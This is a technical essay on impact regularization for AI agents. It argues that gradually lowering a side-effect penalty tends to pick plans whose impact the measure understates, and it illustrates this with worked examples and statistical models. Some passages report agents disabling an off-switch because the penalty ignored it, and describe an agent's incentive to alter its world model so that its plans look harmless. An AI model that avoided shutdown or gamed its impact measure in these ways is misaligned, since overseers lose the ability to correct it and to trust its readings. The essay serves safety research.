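# Why lowering a side-effect penalty tends to select plans whose impact is underestimated

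## Side-effect penalties and the proposal to lower them gradually

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The agent is a program that chooses actions to maximize a numerical score, the reward, and the penalty grows with some measurement of how much those actions disturb everything else. Researchers also call this approach impact regularization, or low-impact AI. Common advice is to start with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then lower it a little at a time until the agent does something useful. The first plans to become attractive as the penalty falls are those with low measured impact relative to their reward, and the measurement may be low because it underestimates a plan's actual impact.

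### The penalised objective

Suppose a household robot earns reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show how damage can arise without malice or malfunction. The reward has no term for the vase, so a path that breaks it and saves two seconds earns more than a path around it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier statement of the general point by Dario Amodei and colleagues, that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may express indifference to all the others, and an agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

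If the designers added the vase to the reward, they would also have to add the carpet, the cat and anything else the robot might encounter. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide what designers want into a part about the task and a part about the environment. They argue that the environment part is more prone to error because it has to cover everything that can happen beyond the task. Designers can use a general penalty on change instead of listing all of these things.

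Call a complete course of action that the agent could choose a plan, and call the plan of doing nothing inaction. Each plan has a task reward u, which is its score on the assigned task, and a measured impact M, which is the number that some impact measure assigns to it. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

u − λM,

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much a unit of measured impact costs.

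Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving, minus 0.01 for every second on the way. Going straight through the vase takes five seconds, for a reward of 0.95, and the detour takes seven, for a reward of 0.93. The measured impact is 1 for the path that breaks the vase and 0.05 for the detour, which still wears the carpet slightly. Inaction has zero reward and zero impact. At λ = 100, the detour scores 0.93 − 5 = −4.07, so the robot stays put. The detour beats inaction once λ drops below 18.6. The path through the vase beats the detour only when λ is below about 0.02, because the two seconds saved then outweigh the extra penalty for breaking the vase.

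Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the omelette earns a reward of 1 and breaking the eggs has a measured impact of 1, the robot will make the omelette at any λ below 1. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore protects the vase and still produces the omelette, whereas a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. This flexibility is the main reason they give for preferring a penalty to a constraint.

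All of this arithmetic uses M, but the designers care about the true impact T, which is the size of the side effects that matter to them. When T exceeds M, the underestimate is the difference T − M, or the ratio T/M when it is more natural to compare sizes by factors. The example implicitly assumed that T and M were equal, but with real measures they may differ.

### What goes into a measurement

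According to *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), an agent needs a default world to compare with, a measure of the distance from that world, and a model that predicts the effects of its actions before it can judge its own impact. Researchers call the default world the baseline, and each obvious choice of baseline causes problems in some cases.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Under that baseline, the movement of a clock's hands and a person eating lunch both count as impact. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent using this baseline can have a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would count as impact.

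An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would have been without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal running through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. Later authors mostly use a "no-op", an action that does nothing. With this baseline, an agent can reduce its penalty by offsetting, which means undoing the effects of its own task. For example, if an agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt just before it falls, the vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

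Turner and colleagues therefore use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The rescued vase becomes the new default, so the agent has no reason to break it. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described a drawback of this baseline in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping, the open door becomes part of the default, along with any wind or burglars that come through it, and closing the door counts as an impact. Krakovna had earlier favoured the stepwise baseline but no longer did, and she thought the right choice of baseline was still an open question. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction is sometimes dangerous, as when an agent is driving a car on a highway.

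Choosing the distance is no easier. Naiff and Goel retell an argument by Stuart Armstrong in which an agent works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison. A usable measure has to weigh changes roughly as people would, which brings back some of the difficulty the penalty was supposed to avoid. Krakovna said in the same interview that a measure without any information about human values probably could not be useful.

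Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which helps tip a very close election. The effect is large, but they want it to count as low impact because nobody could have predicted it, so they score the agent on predictable effects. This is reasonable, but it makes M depend on the quality of the agent's own model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that this model is always imperfect, and that the agent even has an incentive to alter it so that its plans look harmless.

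### Three proposed measures

**Coarse-grained world variables.** Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values has one probability given that the AI is on and another given that it is off. One version of M is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any combination. They hope that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

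**Relative reachability**, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures lost options. For every possible state s of the environment, it compares how easily the agent can reach s from the baseline state and from the actual state. M is the average loss in reachability, with gains counted as zero. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one.

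**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which represent other goals it might have had. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty for a is the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, divided by a scaling factor, where ∅ is doing nothing. Gains in ability count as much as losses, partly so that the agent can't avoid shutdown without a penalty. In their small test environments, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour.

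### Starting heavy and lowering

None of these measures determines a value for λ. The weight has to convert between unrelated units, such as reward for paperclips and unreachable states. Setting it too high makes the agent useless, and setting it too low means the penalty no longer protects anything.

The most obvious solution, which Armstrong and Levinstein call tuning the dial, is to start with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing, then gradually reduce it until the AI takes some action that increases the task reward u. They also want u to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, so that an enormous task reward can never outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. The same idea recurs in later work. Turner and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ in a grid puzzle where the agent must get past a crate without wedging it in a corner. Side effects appeared at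 small values of λ, and they concluded that one can "seemingly" decrease the weight until the agent becomes effective. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna called starting high and reducing the weight the default answer, though an ad hoc one, and said that a wide range of values had worked well in a similar box-pushing environment.

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) proposes slowly raising an allowance for impact, R, instead of lowering λ directly. TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, first author on *Conservative Agency*. The agent maximises utility minus impact divided by R, so R equals 1/λ. Since R = 1 is not safe in itself, the post suggests starting R at the impact of making one paperclip and raising it in steps of that size. It also proves results about the order in which plans become optimal, and gives conditions for a buffer between the reasonable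 plans and the catastrophic ones. Those conditions concern measured impact, and the post assumes a measure that rates catastrophes as high-impact and reasonable plans as low-impact.

Naiff and Goel restate the method and make its assumptions explicit. It works if the change from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective" is smooth enough to leave a usable range in between, and if people can tell when they have left that range. They doubt the second condition as much as the first, because the agent may foresee long-term effects of its plan that its overseers do not.

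Armstrong and Levinstein had already raised two objections to their own proposal. The designers might lower the weight for a million steps while nothing happens, then skip the safe range on the next step and get dangerous behaviour. There might also be no safe range at all, because reports and discussion of the mere fact that the AI did something could change economic policy or the course of AI development.

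### The remaining question

Suppose the steps are small and at least one available plan does the job with little harm. Does the procedure find such a plan, or does it favour plans whose impact the measure underestimates?

The robot and vase example shows how lowering the penalty gradually could fail. If the measure misses the vase, perhaps because none of its variables depends on the vase, the straight path might read 0.04 instead of 1, with every other number unchanged. As λ falls, the straight path then becomes better than inaction at 0.95 ÷ 0.04, or about 23.8, before the detour does at 18.6. The straight path also has the higher reward and the lower reading, so the detour is not optimal at any λ. Even if the designers lower λ in tiny steps, the first plan other than inaction to become optimal will be the one that breaks the vase.

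A constructed example shows only that this can happen, but it also tends to happen when an agent chooses among many plans using measurements that contain errors. The plan that ranks first is then disproportionately likely to be one whose impact the measure has understated. This is true even if the agent isn't looking for loopholes and simply chooses the plan that looks best. The project with the highest forecast return usually earns less than its forecast for the same reason. Statisticians and decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

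Earlier work makes parts of this argument. Arbital's entry *Low impact* warns that if the impact measure is imperfect, the new best plan may resemble the old harmful one, changed just enough to fall into a special case that does not count as impact. *Towards a New Impact Measure* opens with a quotation about the need for a measure that no clever strategy can evade. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) discusses the general version, in which optimising for a measure of some target implicitly seeks out the places where the two diverge. It calls this Goodhart's curse and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

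Lindner and colleagues come closest to making this argument about λ. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty therefore favors a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Tuning λ cannot fix this, because the plant either stands idle or risks releasing poison. However, they treat the problem as a flaw in what the measure counts, and their objection to lowering λ step by step is the sudden jump.

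There seems to be no earlier direct statement that gradual lowering itself selects for underestimated impact. The argument combines the tuning proposal with the optimizer's curse. If inaction scores zero on both u and M, a plan can beat it only when u > λM, which means M < u/λ. When u is bounded and λ is still high, the first useful plan must therefore have a small measured impact. Its true impact T can be any size unless M and T agree for the selected plan.

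## Which plan is chosen first as the penalty falls

A plan with task reward u and measured impact M scores u − λM, and inaction scores zero. The plan therefore beats inaction once

λ < u/M.

As λ falls from a very high value, it reaches the threshold of the plan with the largest u/M first, so the first useful plan chosen is the one with the most task reward per unit of measured impact. Other plans may have a lower measured impact or do the task much better.

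The grid experiments of Turner and colleagues include a simple case of this threshold. Their agents earned a reward (u) of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ended the episode. Agents can't collect auxiliary reward after the episode ends, so the scaled penalty (M) for finishing was exactly 1. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, which puts the threshold at 1, and the agents never finished at the goal when λ was above 1.

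The ratio u/M only settles the contest with inaction. Once the agent has a useful plan, a rival has to beat that plan. Suppose the current plan has reward u₁ and measured impact M₁, and a rival has more of both, u₂ and M₂. The rival scores higher when u₂ − λM₂ > u₁ − λM₁, which rearranges to

λ < (u₂ − u₁)/(M₂ − M₁).

The choice now depends on the extra reward per unit of extra measured impact. TurnTrout illustrates this with odd jobs, where money is the reward and time is the impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, a newspaper round pays $45 for four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 for one hour. In this example λ is the value of an hour of free time. Someone who values an hour at more than $20 stays at home, and just below $20 mowing is the best choice. The newspaper round pays only $25 more than mowing for three more hours, so it becomes the best choice only when an hour is worth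 less than about $8.33, even though it averages $11.25 an hour. Gardening is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time.

### The order of plans as a set of straight lines

Each plan's score can be plotted against λ, with λ on the horizontal axis, as a straight line that starts at height u when λ is zero and slopes downwards at a rate of M. Inaction is a flat line at zero. The agent picks the plan whose line is highest at the current λ, and lowering the penalty means moving from right to left.

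Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a plan that loses the top position can't regain it later. Each plan is therefore optimal on at most one interval of λ, which TurnTrout proves as a lemma. As λ falls, the top line gets steeper at every crossing, so task reward and measured impact both rise with each change of plan. When λ is almost zero, the agent picks the plan with the greatest task reward regardless of impact. TurnTrout describes this by calling low-impact agents "naive maximizers in the limit".

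Another of the post's theorems is that each replacement gains less reward per unit of extra measured impact than the one before, as with the $20 for the first hour of work and $8.33 for each of the next three. The first useful plan always gains the most reward per unit of measured impact of any available plan.

Many plans never become optimal. Gardening never does, because mowing beats it outright. A plan can also fail to become optimal when no single rival is at least as good on both pay and time. For example, a fourth job that pays $25 for two hours would pay more than mowing and take less time than the newspaper round. But its second hour adds only $5 to what mowing pays, so the newspaper round overtakes mowing before the new job does, and the new job is never the best choice.

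This pattern is well known outside AI safety. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for problems with several objectives, calls such options unsupported, meaning that they are reasonable compromises but no weighted sum of the objectives selects them. In health economics the term is extended dominance. *Cost-effectiveness simulation and analysis of colorectal cancer screening* excludes screening strategies for this reason, then compares the remaining ones by their extra cost per extra year of life, with a ceiling of $50,000. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent, with cost in place of impact.

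In principle, the designers could work out the whole order in advance and check it for problems. TurnTrout gives an algorithm for this, but its running time grows with the square of the number of plans, which is usually huge. The order would also depend on M, so a plan whose impact M badly underestimates would look better than it is on the list too.

### One wrong reading among five plans

Suppose an agent can choose between inaction and four useful plans. The impact measure is accurate for all of them except plan B, which has a true impact T of 12 but a measured impact of 1.2. Perhaps B's main side effect falls in a blind spot, a kind of effect that the measure counts too little or not at all.

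| Plan | Task reward u | True impact T | Measured impact M | u/T | u/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| D | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the penalty used true impact, the agent would first choose A, at λ = 2. It would switch to C at λ = (5 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 1, and to D at λ = (10 − 5)/(100 − 4), or about 0.05. It would never choose B, because C gives more reward for a third of the impact. The designers hope that as they lower λ, the first useful thing the agent does will be A, and that they can stop there.

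With measured impact, B is chosen first, at λ = 3/1.2 = 2.5. C replaces it at λ = (5 − 3)/(4 − 1.2), or about 0.71, and D is again chosen at about 0.05. The designers stop at B, which looks modest because its measured impact is 1.2, but its true impact is 12. With true impact, B is the only useful plan that is not optimal at any λ. Under the measured values, it displaces A, the safest useful plan, which is never chosen.

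Lowering λ further doesn't select A, because the chosen plan's task reward can only rise as the penalty falls, and A has less reward than B. If the designers notice that something is wrong with B and keep lowering λ, they get C and then D. If they raise λ again, they go back to inaction. They could get A only by removing B from the list or correcting its impact estimate, and either would require them to know that B was the problem.

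The error has to be quite large for B to come first. If B's measured impact were above 2, B would never be optimal, so the measure could understate its impact almost sixfold without affecting the agent's choices. Between 1.5 and 2, B would appear after A and before C, and designers who stopped at the first useful plan would still get A. B comes first only if its measured impact is below 1.5, which is an underestimate of more than eightfold. The error needed to put a plan ahead of its competitors depends on how good those competitors are, and would be much smaller if the plans were more closely matched.

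Overstating a plan's impact can also change the order. If A had a reading of 2 and all the other readings were correct, C would come first, at 1.25, and A would never appear. The designers would get a true impact of 4 when they could have had a useful plan with an impact of 1. Naiff and Goel suggest that overstating impact is the safer mistake, since it merely constrains the agent more than necessary. That is true of the plan with the overstated reading, but ruling out that plan can lead to the choice of one with a higher impact. This is still a milder failure than getting B, and at least the reading for the chosen plan is accurate.

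### When every reading is wrong by the same factor

A measure can be badly wrong and still put the plans in the right order. Suppose every reading, including B's, is a tenth of the true impact. All the thresholds become ten times as high, so A appears at λ = 20, C at 10 and D at about 0.5, and B never appears. Dividing every M by ten has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing λ by ten. Similarly, Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and λ by the same positive constant leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

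Gradual lowering works well despite this kind of error. The designers watch what the agent does and stop when it does A, whether λ is then 2 or 20, so they don't need to know the scale of the measure. If they had instead fixed λ at 1.5 in advance, they would have got A with correct readings but C with readings ten times too low. Gradual lowering offers no protection when the measure is wrong by different factors for different plans.

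Adding the same amount of impact to every useful plan has a different effect, because inaction doesn't get the addition. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about a possible source of such impact: the mere news that an AI has acted could change economic policy or AI research. Suppose that news adds 3 units of true impact to each useful plan in the example, and that the measure captures all of it. C now has the best ratio, 5/7, and the agent never chooses A. If the news adds more than 92 units, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to D, its most disruptive plan. This happens even though the measure is perfectly accurate, because when every useful plan has such a large impact, the further damage from D is small in proportion to the reward it adds.

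### Plans with a measured impact of zero

The penalty starts heavy so that the agent does nothing at first, but this only works if every useful plan has a measured impact above zero. If a plan has a positive task reward u and M = 0, its score is u at every value of λ, so it always beats inaction. If B's measured impact were 0 instead of 1.2, the agent would carry out B as soon as someone switched it on, even at λ = 1,000,000.

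TurnTrout shows that when the penalty is heavy enough, the agent takes the plan with the lowest measured impact, and reward only breaks ties. In the post's example, the agent prefers a plan with a reward of 0 and a measured impact of 0.99 to one with a reward of a billion and a measured impact of 1. (By the replacement formula, this holds when λ is above 100 billion.) Inaction usually has the lowest measured impact, so the agent chooses it first. But a useful plan with a measured impact of zero ties with inaction on impact and wins on reward.

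An experiment by Turner and colleagues shows how a plan's penalty can be zero. In one of their grids, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. Relative reachability and one version of attainable utility preservation that they tested both ignore gains in options. Agents with these penalties disabled the switch, since staying on takes no options away. A larger λ would not have helped, because the penalty for avoiding shutdown was zero.

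A very small measured impact is almost as bad in practice. If B's measured impact were 0.001, its threshold would be 3,000, so if designers started at λ = 1,000, the agent would act immediately. This would at least warn them that the agent had found a plan with a tiny measured impact, because they expected a penalty that large to prevent any action. But unless they inspect the plan first, they get the warning only after the agent has acted.

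### Why smaller steps don't help

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's objections to lowering the weight was that a single step might jump over the safe range. Smaller steps help when the agent has a safe plan that is optimal over some interval of λ. In the five-plan example, when the penalty uses true impact, A is optimal between λ = 1 and λ = 2. Designers who went from λ = 3 to λ = 0.5 would skip that interval and get C, but with smaller steps they would get A.

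The order in which plans become optimal depends only on their rewards and measured impacts. Step size determines which parts of that order the designers see. With measured impact, B is optimal for penalties from 2.5 down to 0.71 and A is never optimal, so smaller steps make it more certain that the designers will stop at B. A careless step from 5 to 0.5 would skip B and land on C, whose true impact is a third of B's. Nobody would recommend this as a method, but it shows that caution about step size addresses a different problem from underestimated impact.

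Lowering the penalty may also never select a gentle plan, even with perfect measurement and endless intermediate options. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on training neural networks, gives a mathematical example of this. Adapted to reward and impact, the example has an agent choose a number x between 0 and π/2, where 0 is inaction. Its task reward is 1 − cos x and its impact is sin x. Both rise smoothly from 0 to 1, so there is a plan for every level of impact in between.

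The reward per unit of impact is (1 − cos x)/sin x, which equals tan(x/2) and grows with x. For example, the plan at x = π/3 has a reward of 0.5 and an impact of about 0.87, a ratio of 0.58. The most drastic plan, at π/2, has the highest ratio, 1, so the agent does nothing while λ is above 1 and chooses that plan once λ falls below 1. No value of λ makes any plan in between the unique best choice, so the designers would see a sudden jump however slowly they lowered λ.

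This happens whenever small interventions achieve little and large ones achieve disproportionately more. If returns diminish instead, as they do with many ordinary tasks, the agent chooses the intermediate plans one after another as the penalty falls. It is hard to say in advance which case applies to a powerful agent with an open-ended task. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for such gaps around a given limit requires knowing the trade-off curve there, and finding the curve means solving the problem that the penalty was supposed to make easier.

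### A cap instead of a penalty

The designers could also set a hard cap on measured impact, raise it slowly from near zero, and let the agent choose the plan with the highest task reward among those under the cap. A plan's reward would then no longer affect when it becomes available, because that would depend only on its measured impact.

In the five-plan example, plan A is selected when the cap reaches 1, B replaces it at 1.2, C at 4 and D at 100. Raising the cap slowly therefore selects A first, even though B's reading is wrong by a factor of ten.

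| Plan | Optimal λ, using true impact | Optimal λ, using measured impact | Optimal cap on measured impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | above 2 | above 2.5 | below 1 |
| A | 1 to 2 | never | 1 to 1.2 |
| B | never | 0.71 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 4 |
| C | 0.05 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.71 | 4 to 100 |
| D | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | 100 or more |

TurnTrout proves that every plan selected as the penalty falls is also selected, in the same order, as a cap rises, and that the cap can select additional plans in between. The rising cap skips a plan only if some other plan has more reward and no more measured impact. This also holds in the smooth example with sines and cosines, where a cap of 0.5 selects the plan whose impact is 0.5.

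Raising a cap in small steps is useful because the agent chooses A only when the cap is between 1 and 1.2, so designers who went from 0.9 to 1.3 would miss it. But a plan with a reward of 0.01 and an impact of 0.1, which would never be optimal under the penalty in this example, would be chosen before A as a cap rose. With a large set of plans, the designers might have to go through a great many nearly worthless ones, running the agent or inspecting its plan each time.

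Researchers disagree about which rule is better. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson imagines a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Its ratio of utility to impact is so high that a penalty would select it almost immediately, so Hobson prefers a constraint. TurnTrout replies that utility lies between 0 and 1, which rules out such a plan. But even with that bound, a plan with a modest reward has an enormous ratio if its measured impact is close enough to zero. TurnTrout still prefers the penalty, partly because it tends to put catastrophes later in the order.

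Ramirez and colleagues favour constraints for non-negotiable requirements, partly because a limit has the same units as the thing it limits, while a penalty weight means nothing on its own. They trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. A finer search might have found a weight that worked, as they acknowledge. They also argue that relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight can look like routine tuning. But they recommend penalties for proxy quantities with no clear threshold, and measured impact fits that description fairly well, because nobody knows how many unreachable states are acceptable.

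Like a penalty, a cap restricts measured impact M but not true impact T. At a cap of 1.2, the agent carries out B, which has a true impact of 12. As the cap rises, the agent chooses A before B only because B's measured impact, though an underestimate, is still slightly higher than A's. If B's measured impact were 1 or less, B would offer more reward than A for no more measured impact, and the agent would never choose A under a cap or a penalty.

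## How choosing among plans turns measurement error into underestimation

The five-plan example assumed that the one badly misread plan was also attractive. The optimizer's curse makes this likely.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company has to choose between three investments, each worth exactly zero. Analysts estimate the three values separately, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The company picks the investment with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the company overestimates its gain by an average of 0.85.

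The example comes from a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University, which Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces in part. Smith and Winkler use it to show that the optimizer's curse arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low, and picking the highest one favors those that are too high.

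The effect grows with the number of options. With ten options of equal value, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the estimates. The online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also tried three investments with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 3, the company picks the best one 98% of the time and the average disappointment is only 0.07. At Δ = 1, it still picks the best one 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 article gave this last figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Even correct choices tend to disappoint, because the best investment is more likely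 to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

### When the lowest reading wins

Lower impact estimates are more attractive, so here the curse leads to underestimation instead of overestimation. If three plans all have a true impact of 10 and their readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest reading will average 8.3.

Investors face this version of the problem when they try to minimize risk. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) describes an investor who chooses between two assets, each with a true standard deviation of returns of 10%. The investor estimates each asset's risk from ten periods of returns and buys the one that looks safer. Over many repetitions, the average risk forecast for the purchased asset is 8.7%, below the true 10%. A passive investor who always holds the first asset also makes errors, but without this bias.

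In half of the trials the two investors hold the same asset and have seen the same returns. Shepard argues that they should still forecast different risks, because one of them chose the asset for its low estimated risk. The same applies to plans. An unbiased measure of impact is right on average for plans drawn at random, but too low on average for plans that an agent picks partly for their low readings. Designers who validate a measure on random plans would therefore be too confident in it when they apply it to the plan the agent chose.

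### Errors in a fixed formula

Analysts' estimates vary by chance, but an impact measure may be a fixed formula that always gives the same plan the same number. In that case, the error varies from plan to plan, with M too low for some plans and too high for others. The designers don't know which plans are which, so the best they can do is treat each plan's error as a draw from the range of errors that the formula makes.

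Part of the argument needs no probability at all. Let X be the plan that the agent picks at some value of λ, and let Y be the plan it would pick if the penalty used true impact. X must score at least as well as Y on measured impact, and Y must score at least as well as X on true impact:

u(X) − λM(X) ≥ u(Y) − λM(Y)

u(X) − λT(X) ≤ u(Y) − λT(Y)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the rewards. Dividing by λ then leaves

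T(X) − M(X) ≥ T(Y) − M(Y).

So the underestimate for X, the plan the agent picks, is at least as large as the underestimate for Y, the plan it should have picked. Ben-Haim proves the optimizer's curse in the same two steps. If the errors average zero for every plan, the expected underestimate for Y is zero, and the expected underestimate for X can't be negative.

When the penalty is heavy, Y is often inaction, which has a measured and true impact of zero, so the inequality becomes T(X) ≥ M(X). If an agent acts at a penalty that would have kept it idle under a perfect measure, the measure must have underestimated its plan's impact. In the earlier example, plan B became preferable to inaction at λ = 2.5, although under a perfect measure no useful plan would have been preferable until λ fell to 2.

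In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of employment. ("Winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the value of the item.) They built the simulation so that no method of assignment could beat random placement. The standard approach fits a model to past placements, finds the assignment that the model rates best, and uses a model again to predict the benefit. It predicted gains of around 60%, although there was no real gain.

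False gains can come from a model with the wrong form as well as from noisy data. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even with unlimited data. It can also happen when the model has done well on past cases, because errors that are small for ordinary placements can become large for the placements that an optimized policy selects. Similarly, an impact measure could be accurate on the everyday plans that designers test it on but inaccurate on the plans that an agent selects.

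The mistake is also easy to make. Bastani and colleagues found 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. Of these, 53 evaluated the decisions with the same kind of model used to choose them, and 35 of those used exactly the same model. Designers make the same mistake when they look at M to reassure themselves about a plan that the agent chose using M.

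### How the underestimate depends on the penalty weight

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the agent compares N plans, each with measured impact M = T + e, where T is the true impact and e is the error. Across plans, the task reward u, T and e are independent and normally distributed, and e has mean zero. The model leaves out inaction for now, so it describes which useful plan scores highest at a given λ.

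Each plan's score is

u − λM = u − λT − λe.

The score is a sum of three independent parts, with variances var(u), λ²var(T) and λ²var(e). (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Let s be the standard deviation of the whole score:

s = √(var(u) + λ²(var(T) + var(e))).

Let m be the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For N = 1,000, m is about 3.24. The winning plan therefore scores m × s above the mean, on average.

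Some of that lead comes from a high reward, some from a low true impact and some from a favorable error. With independent normal variables, each part contributes on average in proportion to its share of the total variance. The error part, −λe, has a share of λ²var(e)/s², so its average value for the winning plan is λ²var(e) × m/s. The underestimate T − M equals −e, so dividing by λ gives

expected underestimate = λ · var(e) · m / √(var(u) + λ²(var(T) + var(e))).

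If all three variances are 1 and N is 1,000, the winning plan differs from the average plan as follows.

| Penalty weight λ | Task reward above average | Measured impact below average | True impact below average | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 4.57 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 3.74 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

At λ = 10, the reward accounts for only 1 part in 201 of the variance in scores. The agent in effect looks for the lowest reading, and since true impact and error vary equally, half of that reading's distance below average is error. Raising λ further adds almost nothing to the underestimate, which can't exceed about 2.29 at any λ. At λ = 0.1, the reward accounts for nearly all of the variance, so M has little effect on the agent's choice and the agent has little tendency to pick plans with favorable errors.

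The underestimate is thus largest under heavy penalties and shrinks as λ falls. This is a drawback for gradual lowering, because the designers would stop where readings for the chosen plan are least reliable. But it doesn't justify a light penalty, which makes the reading more accurate but selects a more disruptive plan. The winning plan's true impact is 2.29 below average at λ = 10 and 0.32 below average at λ = 0.1.

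Reducing measurement error shrinks the underestimate more than proportionally. At λ = 10, halving the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.5 cuts the underestimate by more than two-thirds, from 2.29 to 0.72. This happens because the errors are smaller and also have less influence on which plan is chosen.

### The first useful plan

The normal model is less suitable for studying the first useful plan. It allows negative impacts, gives a tiny intervention the same spread of errors as a huge one, and doesn't include inaction as an option. Since the first plan to beat inaction has the highest ratio u/M, it makes more sense to describe errors as factors, so that a plan's measured impact might be half or twice its true impact.

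Suppose that a plan's measured impact M is its true impact T multiplied by an error factor, and that u, T and the error factor are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. Log-normal quantities are always positive, and most values are modest while a few are very large. Let each logarithm have a variance of 1, and let the error factor have a median of 1, so that the measure is as likely to understate a plan's impact as to overstate it. About two-thirds of measurements then fall within a factor of 2.7 of the true impact.

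The plan with the highest u/M also has the highest value of

ln u − ln M = ln u − ln T − ln(error factor).

The three parts have equal variances, so the standard deviation of the total is √3. With 1,000 plans, the winner is on average 3.24 × √3 above the mean, and each part contributes a third of that, or 3.24/√3 ≈ 1.87. Since these are logarithms, 1.87 corresponds to a factor of e^1.87, or about 6.5. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the error.)

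The first useful plan therefore has about 6.5 times the task reward of the median plan. Its true impact is about 6.5 times lower than the median, and M understates that impact by another factor of about 6.5, so its measured impact is about 42 times lower. These figures are averages on the logarithmic scale. In about two cases out of three, M understates the impact by a factor of roughly 3 to 15. The reading is accurate or too high for only about 1% of first useful plans, compared with half of plans drawn at random.

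Still, the first plan need not be the one whose impact is most underestimated. Among 1,000 plans, the worst underestimate would be about 26-fold, and around 30 plans would be underestimated more than 6.5-fold. Most of these don't come first because a favorable error isn't enough to make up for their mediocre rewards or large true impacts. The agent selects for a combination of good features and favorable error, so its choice usually has some of both.

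The first useful plan is still unusually gentle, with a true impact 6.5 times below typical despite the unreliable measure. With a perfect measure, the first useful plan would have a true impact about 9.9 times below typical, so the errors raise the true impact of the agent's choice by only about half. The designers greatly overestimate how gentle the plan is, but they are right that it is gentler than most. Whether it is safe depends on how dangerous a typical plan is, and on whether errors are equally spread for all plans and extreme errors are rare, as assumed here.

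### How the number of plans matters

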